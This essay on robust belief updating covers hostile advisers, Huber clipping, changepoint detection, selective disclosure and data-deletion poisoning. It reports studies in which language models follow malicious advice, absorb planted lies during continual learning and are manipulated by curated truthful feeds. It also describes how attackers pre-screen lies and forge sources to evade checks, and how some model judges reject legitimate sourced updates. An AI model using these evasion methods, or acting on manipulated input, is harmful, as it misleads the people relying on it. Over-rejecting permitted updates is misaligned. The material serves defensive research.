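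Their example is a text message asking for money. A family member sends one with probability 2/3 if they need money and 1/3 if they don't. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so an agent that trusted the messages completely would draw the same conclusion from either. But a scammer posing as either sender always asks for money. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a scammer and a 50 per cent chance that the sender needs money. The family member's message raises the second probability to 66 per cent. The acquaintance's message leaves it at 50 per cent, because the agent becomes almost 99 per cent sure that the message is a scam.

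Noor and Yang prove that an agent must update on a mixture of this kind if its conclusions depend on more than the likelihood ratio but it keeps the other properties they use to characterise Bayesian updating. Distrusting a source is therefore not a reason to abandon Bayes' rule.

The agent still has to choose ρ. The trust region sets it to the hostile adviser's worst strategy. If the doctor instead expected a hostile AI to report random numbers, a report of 0.99 would lead to a belief of 0.94 at τ = 0.9, compared with 0.76 under the trust region. A hostile AI could exploit that expectation by sending only extreme reports. Noor and Yang note that a strategic sender's ρ can also change with the process it claims to use, because the claim determines which signal is most persuasive.

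Distrust can also bias an agent when the source is honest. If ρ is pure noise, the agent's beliefs move less than the evidence warrants, and on average they drift towards whatever the agent already thought likely. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 90 per cent and consults an honest source that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the agent assigns a 50 per cent chance to the source tossing a coin, its average belief after hearing the source is 91.4 per cent. With complete trust, the average would stay at 90 per cent.

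### Relaxing the assumptions

The agent rarely knows α, but the trust region tolerates moderate errors in estimating it. A doctor who uses the region for α = 0.9 does at least as well as one working alone if the true value is above about 0.73. As with the contamination fraction, an agent that knows only a range for α should plan for the worst case, which here is the lowest value.

Many bad advisers do less harm than the worst case. Dworczak and Smolin say their criterion reflects an inability to rule out any kind of misbehaviour, and not necessarily a belief that a misaligned AI is out to do damage. An adviser who always says the opposite of the truth is very useful once the agent knows it. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a system that learns from several experts' preferences and estimates how far to trust each expert. The system assigned strongly negative trust to an expert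 who consistently reversed its answers, and used its answers by inverting them. When the expert reversed only a quarter or half of its answers, the estimated trust was near zero or mildly positive, and the system gave the answers less weight. An adversary who knows that the agent learns this way would therefore mix truth and lies.

The trust region may have the same shape even when the agent doesn't assume the worst. Dworczak and Smolin point to a model by Alonso and Padró i Miquel in which two opposed parties manipulate the news, one to raise the public's belief and the other to lower it. The public again takes moderate reports at face value and treats extreme ones as if they lay at the ends of an interval.

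An agent can also limit how many decisions an adviser influences. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a designer who knows what share of patients need a treatment and lets an AI say which ones, based on characteristics the designer chooses to reveal. If 25 per cent need treatment and the AI sees only a characteristic that separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1 per cent to receive the wrong treatment. Its advice can still decide how that 1 per cent are treated, whereas a trust region limits the influence of every report. The method suits an agent that faces many similar cases and has reliable overall figures, which an agent investigating a single claim doesn't have.

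With several advisers, the agent can compare their reports. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider experts who each answer yes or no, at most k of whom are hostile. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in ways the agent doesn't know. If the penalty is the absolute error and the hostile share is small enough, the best rule is to discard the k lowest and k highest answers and average the rest. With ten experts, at most two of them hostile, seven yeses give a probability of 5/6 and eight give a probability of 1, since both dissenters could be hostile. A rule designed for hostile experts can therefore give a more extreme probability than a plain average. The extra error depends on the share of hostile experts, not their number, but the rule fails if one controller can create as many experts as it likes. Guo and Kong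 also find that a small hostile group can do serious damage under broader assumptions about what experts know and report.

The theorem covers only one report from each adviser. Over a longer relationship, a hostile adviser could give good advice until the stakes are high, and an agent that estimated α from the adviser's record would trust the adviser most when the bad advice came.

### When an AI is the reader

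A language model that reads advice as text may not apply the reliability it has been told about, even roughly, whereas a doctor can write down a trust region and follow it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, four-choice questions with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy r. If the predictor picks a wrong answer at random whenever it errs, then under Bayes' rule the hint should change the log odds of the suggested answer by log(3r/(1 − r)), which is zero when r is 25 per cent and negative below that. Raising r from 5 to 95 per cent should increase this change by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

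Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was zero. When the answer came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", their log-odds for it still rose by 0.44 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. For hints attributed to the user's dog, the rise was at least 2, which multiplies the odds by more than 7. In the ordinary hint experiments, the average shift hardly depended on how probable the model already thought the answer was, as if each hint had a fixed likelihood ratio. A hint's influence is therefore limited, but the limit is badly matched to the source's reliability.

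Larger models are more sensitive to a source's reliability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 all followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. But the models that resisted users' unsupported claims also resisted credible corrections. On questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a trustworthy source's 27 per cent of the time. Sonnet 5 did so 78 and 98 per cent of the time, respectively. Instructions that made models defer less to users also made them defer less to credible sources.

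In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) challenged seven models' right and wrong answers with the same kinds of pressure. They separately estimated how readily each model conceded overall and how much more readily it conceded when the user was right. Only the GPT-6 models were good at distinguishing valid challenges from invalid ones. An instruction to change an answer only on checkable evidence mainly changed how readily the models conceded, and improved this ability in just one of them. Such an instruction works much like lowering α for every source, but the agent needs a better estimate of α for each one.

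Dworczak and Smolin suggest putting the trust region in a separate layer between AI components, so that the component making the decision receives only the clipped report. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) built a defence with a similar separation in *Under the Influence*. Their agents had to find a safe download among malicious websites, choose an online listing without falling for a scam, or select a code change that fixed a vulnerability. Another model, which knew the right answer, gave either helpful or malicious advice. Across six frontier models, malicious advice lowered the success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points from about 71 per cent, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9 points. The models often acted on malicious advice even though they could tell it from helpful advice. When asked to score the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave an average of 0.54 to helpful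 advice and −0.47 to malicious advice.

The defence uses three separate queries. One extracts the recommended action from the advice, another scores that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. The score updates the agent's trust in the adviser, which starts at 0.5. If the recommended action differs from the agent's own choice, the agent follows the advice only if its trust exceeds an estimate of its own competence. This recovered 36.4 points of the loss from malicious advice but gave up 17.2 points of the gain from helpful advice, so the agents performed much as they did without an adviser.

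With the settings Robinson and colleagues used, a first report with a positive score of v raises trust to 0.5 + 0.25v². An agent with an estimated competence of 0.7 will therefore reject a new adviser's first recommendation unless the score is nearly 0.9. Judging by the average results, agents succeed more often without the defence if more than about 68 per cent of advisers are helpful. The defence could still be worth using if a mistake, such as installing a virus, does much more harm than a missed opportunity.

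## What does a cap on influence cost when the surprising evidence is true?

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it hours later, ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. Wired blamed training data that ended before the raid. But ChatGPT got the answer right two days later by searching the web, so CJR blames the software that decides when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson said the question had triggered a flag for "likely fraud", which apparently led the system to spend less computation on it. If so, a defence against false claims kept Perplexity from finding the reports that would have confirmed a true one.

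A cap on influence weakens both lies about a known fact and true news that the fact has changed, because both contradict what an agent believes. In the earlier example of a report worth 9,000 to 1, an agent with the cap needs two independent reports instead of one to believe a true claim. With each ratio capped at 99, four strong reports are enough to overcome odds of 90 million to 1. The harm from the cap therefore depends mostly on how long the agent has to wait for independent reports.

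### Telling an outlier from a lasting change

Statisticians have studied this wait in changepoint detection, which looks for abrupt changes in the process behind a stream of data. An online detector works while readings are still arriving. A forged reading can be identical to the first reading after a real change, so the detector needs later readings to tell them apart.

The standard Bayesian method tracks the run length, the number of readings since the last change. Each new reading x either continues the current run or starts a new one, and the odds of a change are

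h/(1 − h) × p(x | new start) / p(x | current run)

Here h is the prior probability that the level changes at any given step. The two densities are the ones the agent assigns to x if the level has just changed and if it has not.

Suppose a long run of readings has averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, h is 1/100, and the agent expects any new level to be normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. A single reading of 8 then gives odds of almost 60 billion to 1 that the level has changed, and any reading beyond 3.7 makes a change more likely than not. Because the agent restarts its estimate from the new reading, one forged reading of 8 moves the estimate from 0 to about 7.9, however many genuine readings came before it.

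Heavy-tailed errors protected an estimate earlier, but they help much less here. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas explain in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) that such errors make an outlier more probable both before and after a change, so the ratio of the two probabilities moves little. In the example, a single reading of 20 still gives a change a probability of about 94 per cent when the errors follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

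Knoblauch and colleagues instead replace each density f with a score based on the density-power divergence, exp(f^γ/γ − c), where c does not depend on the reading. As f falls to zero, the score approaches a floor above zero, which limits how far one improbable reading can lower the probability of the current run. With γ at 0.15, no single reading in the example can raise the probability of a change above 37 per cent. But two readings of 8 in a row give odds of more than 100 to 1 in favour of a change, because a new level near 8 predicts the second reading much better than the old level does.

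The test data came from a probe lowered into a borehole, where real changes mark new layers of rock and malfunctions produce outliers. The standard method's most likely run length (the time since the last change) dropped to zero 145 times, and more than 90 per cent of these apparent changes were false. The robust method did not mistake any outlier for a change.

Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, tested a faster version on a case that began with planted evidence. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard method found three changes in that day's prices and the robust one found none. The robust method could filter out the false tweet's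 effect because prices recovered so quickly. If the hackers had kept prices down for longer, it would have been reasonable to report a change. Both methods detected the real fall in cryptocurrency prices when the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

### How long a detector must wait

Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, show how robustness produces a delay. Their method divides the stream of readings into segments, each with its own level. Each reading adds a loss that depends on how far it is from its segment's level, and each segment adds a fixed penalty P. The method chooses the division with the lowest total.

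Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and P is 70. Under squared loss, leaving a reading in a segment whose level is a distance d away adds d² to the total. Giving the reading its own segment creates two extra segments, which adds 140, so any reading more than about 12 standard deviations away produces two false changes. With Huber's loss, which grows linearly beyond 2 standard deviations, that threshold rises to 36 standard deviations. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that an extreme enough outlier will always produce false changes if the loss has no ceiling. Huber's loss therefore limits how far one reading can move an estimate, but still lets one reading create a false change.

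If the loss for each reading is capped at L, treating m readings as outliers adds at most mL to the total loss. Giving them their own segment adds a penalty P, so it lowers the total only if mL exceeds P, and the method never finds a segment of P/L readings or fewer. The borehole analysis set L to 4 times the noise variance and P to 70 times, so detecting a change took at least 18 readings. The actual delay was 21 to 27 readings for every change except the last, which was less pronounced and took 40. The penalty had to be high because the noise in neighbouring readings was correlated, which made several odd readings in a row weaker evidence than independent ones would have been. Raising L shortens the delay, but it also lets a shorter run of matching forgeries pass as a real change.

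No detector can avoid some delay when an adversary may be adding readings. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, consider a stream in which each reading has a probability of up to ε of coming from an adversary. Let α be the probability of a false alarm that the agent will accept. They prove that in the worst case, however large the change, the average delay is at least 3/16 of

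log(1/α) / log((1 − ε)/ε)

The ratio (1 − ε)/ε is also the upper limit on the cap in Huber's test, so the formula gives the number of reports at that limit that would multiply to 1/α. If α is one in a million, that number is about 3 when ε is 1 per cent, 6 when it is 10 per cent and 34 when it is 40 per cent. Tang and colleagues propose a detector that achieves the best possible delay, up to constants and logarithmic factors, but it needs ε as an input. In their simulations with 10 per cent contamination, its delay eventually stopped shrinking as the change grew beyond one standard deviation.

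An adversary can hide a small change forever. Suppose ε is 10 per cent and the agent knows only that honest readings have a standard deviation of at most 1. In the worst case, any detector with a false-alarm probability of at most α will miss a shift of 0.22 or less with probability at least 1 − α, however many readings it uses.

The delay can be slight when outliers are rare and nobody planted them. Altamirano and colleagues simulated ten streams of 600 readings, each with 2 per cent outliers. Their robust method took 1.64 readings on average to detect a change, compared with 1.05 for the standard method. Of the changes it reported, 91 per cent were real, compared with 60 per cent for the standard method. They conclude that robustness caused no delay, but ten streams are too few to rule out a small one.

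### Clipping compared with rejection

Once a reading's loss reaches the ceiling, moving the reading further from the estimate makes no difference, so the method in effect rejects it. Fearnhead and Rigaill can accept this because their method always considers the alternative that the level has changed. An agent that rejects surprising readings without considering that alternative can get stuck on a wrong belief.

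Suppose an agent moves its estimate by a tenth of the gap between the estimate and each new reading, and the true value jumps from 0 to 10. If the agent clips gaps at 2, its estimate rises by 0.2 with each reading and is within 2 of the true value after 40 readings. If it ignores every reading more than 2 from its estimate, the estimate stays at 0 however many honest readings arrive. Similarly, an agent weighing two hypotheses that discarded every report with a likelihood ratio above 100 would never be convinced by reports with a ratio of 9,000, even if a hundred independent sources made them.

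Fearnhead and Rigaill point out that clipping readings before adding them up also discards information about whether the surprising ones agree with each other. Readings of 50, 90 and 400 count the same as three readings of 50, although only the three matching readings look like a new level. The faulty borehole readings were scattered like the first set, so checking for agreement helped identify them. This check would help less against a forger, who can make the fake readings agree.

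Clipping seems the better default for an agent that must eventually accept true news, because an extreme forgery shifts the agent's beliefs only slightly, while repeated genuine evidence can still change them. An agent that rejects evidence outright needs some other way to accept true claims it has rejected.

### A language model that learns from a stream of claims

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) tested several accept-or-reject rules on language models that keep learning after their initial training. Three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, read a shuffled stream of short factual claims and trained on those the rule accepted. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model.

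The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, such as their birthplaces and professions, which the models could not already know. It also contained 171 lies at a poison rate of 30 per cent, which most of the experiments used, and 400 lies at the highest rate, 50 per cent. Half of the lies were about the invented people, and half contradicted real facts that the models knew. Some experiments added 100 legitimate updates, which Metales and Grabenheinrich made by taking false versions of known facts and treating them as newly true. Lies about known facts and legitimate updates were therefore the same kind of sentence, and only a trusted source could distinguish them.

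Some recent continual learning methods train on the most surprising inputs, meaning those to which the model gives a low probability. With this rule alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B absorbed 84 to 93 per cent of all lies, depending on the poison rate, and 99 to 100 per cent of lies about known facts. Most of the harm came from training on claims without checking whether they were true, since choosing claims at random was almost as bad. In a direct comparison with equal amounts of training, the model absorbed 89 per cent of lies about known facts with random selection and 99.5 per cent with selection by surprise.

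Another check used the original model's prior beliefs. It held back a claim if the model gave it a probability per token at least about 400 times lower than that of the model's own answer (a token is a word or part of one). Metales and Grabenheinrich measured how well this separated lies from true claims by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen true claim, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.83 for separating lies about known facts from true new facts, but only 0.53 for separating the same kind of lie from legitimate updates. The check held back 77 per cent of these lies and 75 per cent of the updates. The model's confidence in its own answer, which does not depend on the claim, separated lies from new facts about as well. The check therefore mainly detects that a claim is about something the model already knows.

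The experiment's design made a result near 0.5 likely, because the lies and updates came from the same collection of false statements. An agent could probably do somewhat better in practice, since some facts, such as who holds an office, change much more often than others. But a forger can lie about the facts that change often.

Metales and Grabenheinrich also had another language model judge each claim. Two such judges, phi4 and Llama 3.2, accepted only 6 and 4 per cent of lies about known facts, but they accepted just 30 and 40 per cent of legitimate updates that came with a trusted source, even though their instructions said the source was correct. They also rejected every true new fact that had no source.

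A further check tested the model's unrelated knowledge after each batch and undid the training if that knowledge had got worse. This did not filter out lies, because a lie about one fact hardly affects the model's answers about others. With a simulated judge that was right 70 per cent of the time, lies made up 14.7 per cent of the learned claims with the check and 15.3 per cent without it.

A trusted-source route was added to recover legitimate updates. If the prior check held a claim back but a trusted source also stated it, the model still learned it. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at a poison rate of 30 per cent, with a simulated judge that was right 90 per cent of the time and trusted sources for half of the true claims.

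| Checks | Legitimate updates learned | New facts learned | Lies about known facts believed | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise only | 99% | 77% | 100% | 257 |
| Surprise and judge | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Surprise, judge and prior | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Surprise, judge, prior and trusted-source route | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |

With the prior check added, the model accepted 7 per cent of lies about known facts, down from 18 per cent, but learned 24 per cent of updates, down from 90 per cent. The trusted-source route raised the share of updates learned to 62 per cent, and to 98 per cent when every true claim had a source. The other two models showed the same pattern.

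No lie came through the route in these runs because none had a matching source. Metales and Grabenheinrich then forged sources for 30 per cent of the lies about known facts. The share of lies about known facts that the model believed rose from 8 to 29 per cent. It learned 65 lies per 1,000 claims, compared with 41 for a system that used the judge without the prior check or the route. Out-of-date sources made the model miss more updates. When 30 per cent of the sourced updates had a source that still gave the old value, the share of updates learned fell from 63 to 48 per cent.

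An attacker with access to the original model can also get past the prior check by testing lies on the model first and submitting just the ones that pass. Only 23 per cent of the lies about known facts passed, but 11.5 per cent of those would also get past phi4. Without this screening, 2.6 per cent of the attacker's lies would get past both.

These were small models and simple claims, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems. The source will probably still matter, because when a lie and a true update are equally surprising, the agent has to look beyond the claim to tell them apart.

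A similar trade-off arises when an assistant remembers a user's preferences. A statement that contradicts its memory may be a real change of mind, a sarcastic remark or an instruction hidden in a document. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that asks the user when it is too uncertain to act. In 480 test episodes, the system followed 83.5 per cent of genuine updates and kept the poisoning rate to 11.5 per cent. Asking takes some of the user's time, but it gives the assistant evidence that is hard to fake with a forged document.

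### Is a permanent cap dogmatic?

Under a permanent cap, no single observation, however conclusive, can overcome a strong enough prior. One objection is that this makes an agent dogmatic, but the cap limits each observation, not their total. Saha and Ramdas developed a sequential version of Huber's test that turns clipped ratios into bets. They proved that if a claim is true and contamination stays within the assumed limit, the agent's money grows exponentially, so the evidence for it eventually passes any threshold.

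Unlike clipping, the prior check in the continual-learning experiments is dogmatic, because it scores each claim once against the original model and further confirmations cannot change the score. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest keeping new, unsourced claims in an erasable memory and training on them only after enough independent chains of reports have confirmed them. They haven't tested this, but it would let evidence accumulate as it does in a clipped test.

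The agent can also shorten the wait by adjusting its limits to the evidence. Huber's limits suit the hardest case the agent might face, so they waste information when the truth is easier to recognise. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a test that learns the right limits as observations arrive. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a coin is unfair, and contamination can change the probability of heads by up to 5 percentage points. If the agent designs its test for a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, it needs about 104 tosses to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. With limits designed for the actual coin, it would need about 24. The paper's bound on the loss from having to learn the limits implies that about 36 tosses are enough for an agent that doesn't know the coin in advance.

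The reply to the charge of dogmatism is weaker when only one source can report the truth, such as a whistleblower or the first doctor to see a new disease. In the 9,000-to-1 example, an agent that assumed a 1 per cent chance of planting was only 8 per cent confident in the claim after one report. That is too cautious if the real chance of planting is far lower, perhaps because the report has a hard-to-forge signature. An agent that applies the same cap to every source will therefore be much too slow to believe the sources that are hardest to fake.

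## Does a cap on each input still protect when inputs are copied, selected or deleted?

Capping each input separately limits how far one forged report can shift the agent's beliefs. It does little against an adversary who posts the same forgery many times, chooses which true reports the agent sees, or deletes reports that would have changed its mind.

### Copies

In the 9,000-to-1 example with ε at 1 per cent, two independent reports made the agent 89 per cent confident. A forger who posts one report on two websites gets the same result, because the clipped test counts the copies as independent.

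The agent can guard against copied reports by treating everything from one source as a single observation. Huber's theory still applies, with ε as the share of hostile sources instead of hostile reports. Suppose the agent is deciding whether a quantity is 0 or 1, the truth is 0, and ten honest sources each supply ten readings with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent clips each reading separately, a hostile source with ten forgeries can move the log odds toward 1 by as much as 15.8. Three such sources outweigh the ten honest ones, as does a single source that posts 28 forgeries. If the agent instead clips each source's combined likelihood ratio, Huber's equations cap that ratio at about 51. A hostile source can then move the log odds by at most 3.9, however much it posts, and the adversary needs about eight sources to outweigh the honest ones. The drawback is that each honest source moves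 the log odds toward 0 by only 3.1 on average, compared with 4.4 when readings are clipped separately.

Honest sources can overlap too, for example when several news sites rewrite the same agency story. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for this. If the sources' errors are normal with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, then k sources are worth

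k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, ten sources are worth about 3.6, and no number of sources is worth more than 5.

A common remedy is to tell a language model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on puzzles that asked a model to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time, and the prompt gave enough information to work out how correlated the errors in one source's reports were. Three agreeing reports from one source should multiply the odds by 6.4 if their errors are independent, by 2.9 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and by 1.9 if the reports are copies. Counting the source once always gives 1.9, which is correct only for copies.

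When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answers without the instruction. With the instruction, they followed the rule in all 744 puzzles and were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies.

An agent on the open web usually has to work out which reports share an origin. Shao and colleagues, discussing *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), note that models do not always use clues about this even when they recognise them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes the weight a message gets, even when nothing in the conversation authenticates it. A cap per source gives no protection if a forger can invent sources. Forged sources also defeated the trusted-source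 route in the continual-learning experiments.

### True reports chosen to mislead

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer cannot lie but can leave facts out. Capping the influence of each statement does not help much, because the arguer can still persuade a buyer with many weak statements.

Suppose a trial of a drug comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it does not, so a favourable trial has a likelihood ratio of 4. The manufacturer presents three favourable trials. Taken at face value, they multiply the odds by 64. But if the manufacturer shows three favourable trials whenever it has them, their real value depends on how many it ran:

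| Trials run | Likelihood ratio of seeing three favourable ones |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 64 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 1.05 |

The trials a manufacturer leaves out can matter more than the ones it shows. If the agent knows that there were ten trials and that the manufacturer would show every favourable one, it can infer that the other seven were unfavourable. The ratio is then 4³/4⁷, or 1 in 256, so seeing only three favourable trials is strong evidence against the drug. Economists call the general effect "unravelling". Bird and Frug (2026), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, summarise the classic result that if people can disclose whatever they like, all private information comes out, because those with the best evidence show it and others then assume that anyone who stays silent has worse evidence. The result can fail when disclosure is costly or when the audience doesn't know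 how much evidence the other side has.

Language models are easy to mislead in this way. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, used cooperating models to arrange truthful material about six news events into social-media feeds that suggested a rumour without stating it as fact. Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models tested accepted the rumour in more than 65 per cent of runs. In one case, posts placed a police officer at the scene when the Charlie Hebdo attack began and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts did not establish. Acceptance stayed above 50 per cent after a majority vote among five runs of the model, or after another model reviewed their reasoning along with the feed. All of them had seen the same selection, so their agreement added no evidence.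 (The experiment measured acceptance of unsupported claims, and some of the rumours may have been true.)

Measuring each post's influence is not enough to catch this. Hu and colleagues found that removing the post with the strongest individual effect lowered belief in the rumour more than removing a random post. But in artificial worlds where they could check the truth, valid evidence produced similar patterns of influence. They therefore built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim. Telling the models the result made their decisions 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate. This test suits simple facts, such as a count or a name, but it could also flag a sound conclusion that depends on combining two posts.

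### Can the agent model whoever made the selection?

In principle, the agent should update on the fact that someone chose to show it an item, as well as on the item itself. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with a fair die. Someone rolls it out of sight and truthfully says that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. Their only other option was to say that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. Ordinary conditioning gives a 3 a probability of 1/4. But the correct probability is 1/6 if the speaker picks a set at random when both are true, and it is zero if the speaker always names the second set when it is true.

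Conditioning on the bare fact is correct only if the speaker was equally likely to report it under every outcome that fits it, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random". Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that this condition holds rather rarely, and in the die example no rule the speaker could follow satisfies it.

If the agent doesn't know the speaker's rule, it can choose the answer with the best worst case, as Huber's test does for forged data. For the first message, van Ommen and colleagues assign probabilities of 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4. A 3 gets 1/6 whichever set the speaker names, so the speaker's choice cannot affect how well the agent predicts. Under the logarithmic score, this answer does better on average than ordinary conditioning, whatever rule the speaker follows.

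The method needs a complete list of what the speaker might have said, and nobody has such a list for web pages. Grünwald and Halpern note that an agent may realise what it should have considered only after it hears the message. Mathematical logic also limits the method. Suppose a speaker recites theorems of arithmetic, and the agent becomes more than 50 per cent confident that the speaker will eventually state every theorem and nothing else. If the agent also trusts the speaker enough to believe whatever it expects the speaker to say, it must already give every theorem a probability above one half and every statement that arithmetic refutes a probability below one half. No computer program can separate the two groups, so no real agent can meet these conditions. The difficulty comes from having to foresee everything the speaker will say, so it arises even when the speaker is perfectly honest.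 It rules out a perfect model of the speaker, but rough ones, like the count of trials above, are still possible.

A much simpler policy is to ignore whatever an interested party offers. If the agent sees a fact only because someone expected it to mislead, updating on it will probably make the agent's beliefs less accurate. Courts and careful investors follow a version of this policy, and mostly accept evidence that is hard to manipulate or comes from someone unlikely to manipulate it. The policy loses almost no information if the manufacturer ran 30 trials, but it throws away a likelihood ratio of 64 if the manufacturer ran only three. If the agent applied the policy too literally, an adversary could also suppress a true fact by stating it, so the agent should still use the fact if it can find it through its own search.

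People can often recover omitted information by checking the original source. A reader's comment on *the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* points out that anyone can compare a journalist's account of a law with its text, and that courts publish their rulings. Checking the original reveals what the journalist left out about the law, though not why the journalist picked that law.

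### When an agent can learn despite selection

Bird and Frug give an exact condition under which selection cannot stop an agent from learning. In their basic model, a reporter sees two independent signals each period and must show the agent exactly one of them. Each signal is good with probability p if a claim is true, and with a lower probability q if it is false.

If the claim is true, the reporter can reduce the frequency of good signals to p² by showing one only when both are good. If the claim is false, the reporter can raise the frequency to 1 − (1 − q)² by showing a good signal whenever there is one. The agent is therefore certain to learn the truth in the long run if

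p² > 1 − (1 − q)²

Otherwise, a reporter who knows the truth can make good signals equally frequent in both cases, and the agent learns nothing from them.

Suppose a reporter sees two signals, each right 80 per cent of the time, and passes on one. The agent then sees signals supporting the claim at least 64 per cent of the time if the claim is true and at most 36 per cent of the time if it is false, so the agent will learn. If each signal is right only 60 per cent of the time, those limits become 36 and 64 per cent, and the reporter can hide the truth. To prevent this, each signal must be right more than about 71 per cent of the time, or about 93 per cent if the reporter can choose one signal out of ten.

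The reporter does not need to know the truth at the start. If signals are right 60 per cent of the time, it can show the agent one signal from each pair at random for seven periods and learn from the ones it keeps back. It then knows enough to make every later report uninformative. If the agent starts from even odds, its confidence can never exceed 94.5 per cent, so it will never act if it requires 95 per cent.

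Bird and Frug extend the condition to other limits on reporting, such as cleaning data. Suppose a reporter takes three readings, each low, middling or high, discards one as unrepresentative and reports the average of the other two. Middling readings appear a third of the time in both the good state and the bad state. The reporter can make the two states look identical if high readings appear 44 per cent of the time in the good state and 22 per cent in the bad state, but not if the figures are 48 and 19 per cent. If the patterns of reports possible in each state overlap by more than a single point, a reporter who knows the truth can produce almost any long-run pattern of beliefs, as long as the agent's average belief equals its prior.

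These guarantees depend on a rule that forces the reporter to disclose something from a known, limited set, as when a company must publish one of every two trials. They do not apply to a forger who can choose from the whole web.

### Deletion

An adversary who only deletes honest data, the subtractive contamination described in the first section, leaves no false data to detect. For example, an agent might have 100 honest readings with a standard deviation of 1 and be deciding whether the true value is 0 or 1, when it is 0. Deleting about 30 of the lowest readings brings the agent back to even odds. If the agent clips each reading with the limits for ε = 0.01, the adversary has to delete about 31. The cap makes almost no difference because the adversary is removing ordinary evidence, most of it below the cap. More data does not help, since deleting the same share of 10,000 readings has the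 same effect.

*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) studies an attacker who can delete or copy real observations but cannot invent data. A budget B limits the total number of changes, and L limits how many times any observation can appear. The attacker knows the data and the model, and looks for the changes that bring the posterior closest to a chosen target. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) lets the attacker target one quantity or one decision, using the covariance between that quantity and each observation's log-likelihood.

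| Data | Changes | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microcredit trial in Mexico (Carreau and colleagues) | 20 of 16,560 businesses deleted or copied | average effect on profit −4.71, with an interval that just includes zero | 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43 |
| Boston house prices (Carreau and colleagues) | about 7% of 404 entries deleted or copied | effect of the number of rooms 3.2 | 0.8 |
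| Zinc in soil along the Meuse (Naveiro and colleagues) | 20 of 152 sites deleted | effect of frequent flooding 0.42, interval 0.18 to 0.66 | 0.05, interval −0.21 to 0.30 |
| Radon in Minnesota homes (Naveiro and colleagues) | 7 of 919 homes deleted | expected health cost 2,188 | 1,976 |

In the radon example, a regulator must decide whether to order work costing 2,000 on a new home in Lake County. With all the data, the expected health cost of doing nothing exceeds 2,000, so the regulator orders the work. After the seven deletions, all of homes in other counties, the regulator does nothing. The model assumes that counties resemble each other, which makes its estimates more accurate for counties with few measurements but also lets deletions elsewhere change the estimate for Lake County.

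Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the original decision was fairly close, and the microcredit result was uncertain to begin with. The attacker also knew everything about the analysis. The examples show that a few deletions can overturn a conclusion drawn from a large dataset, but they don't show that this is true of every conclusion.

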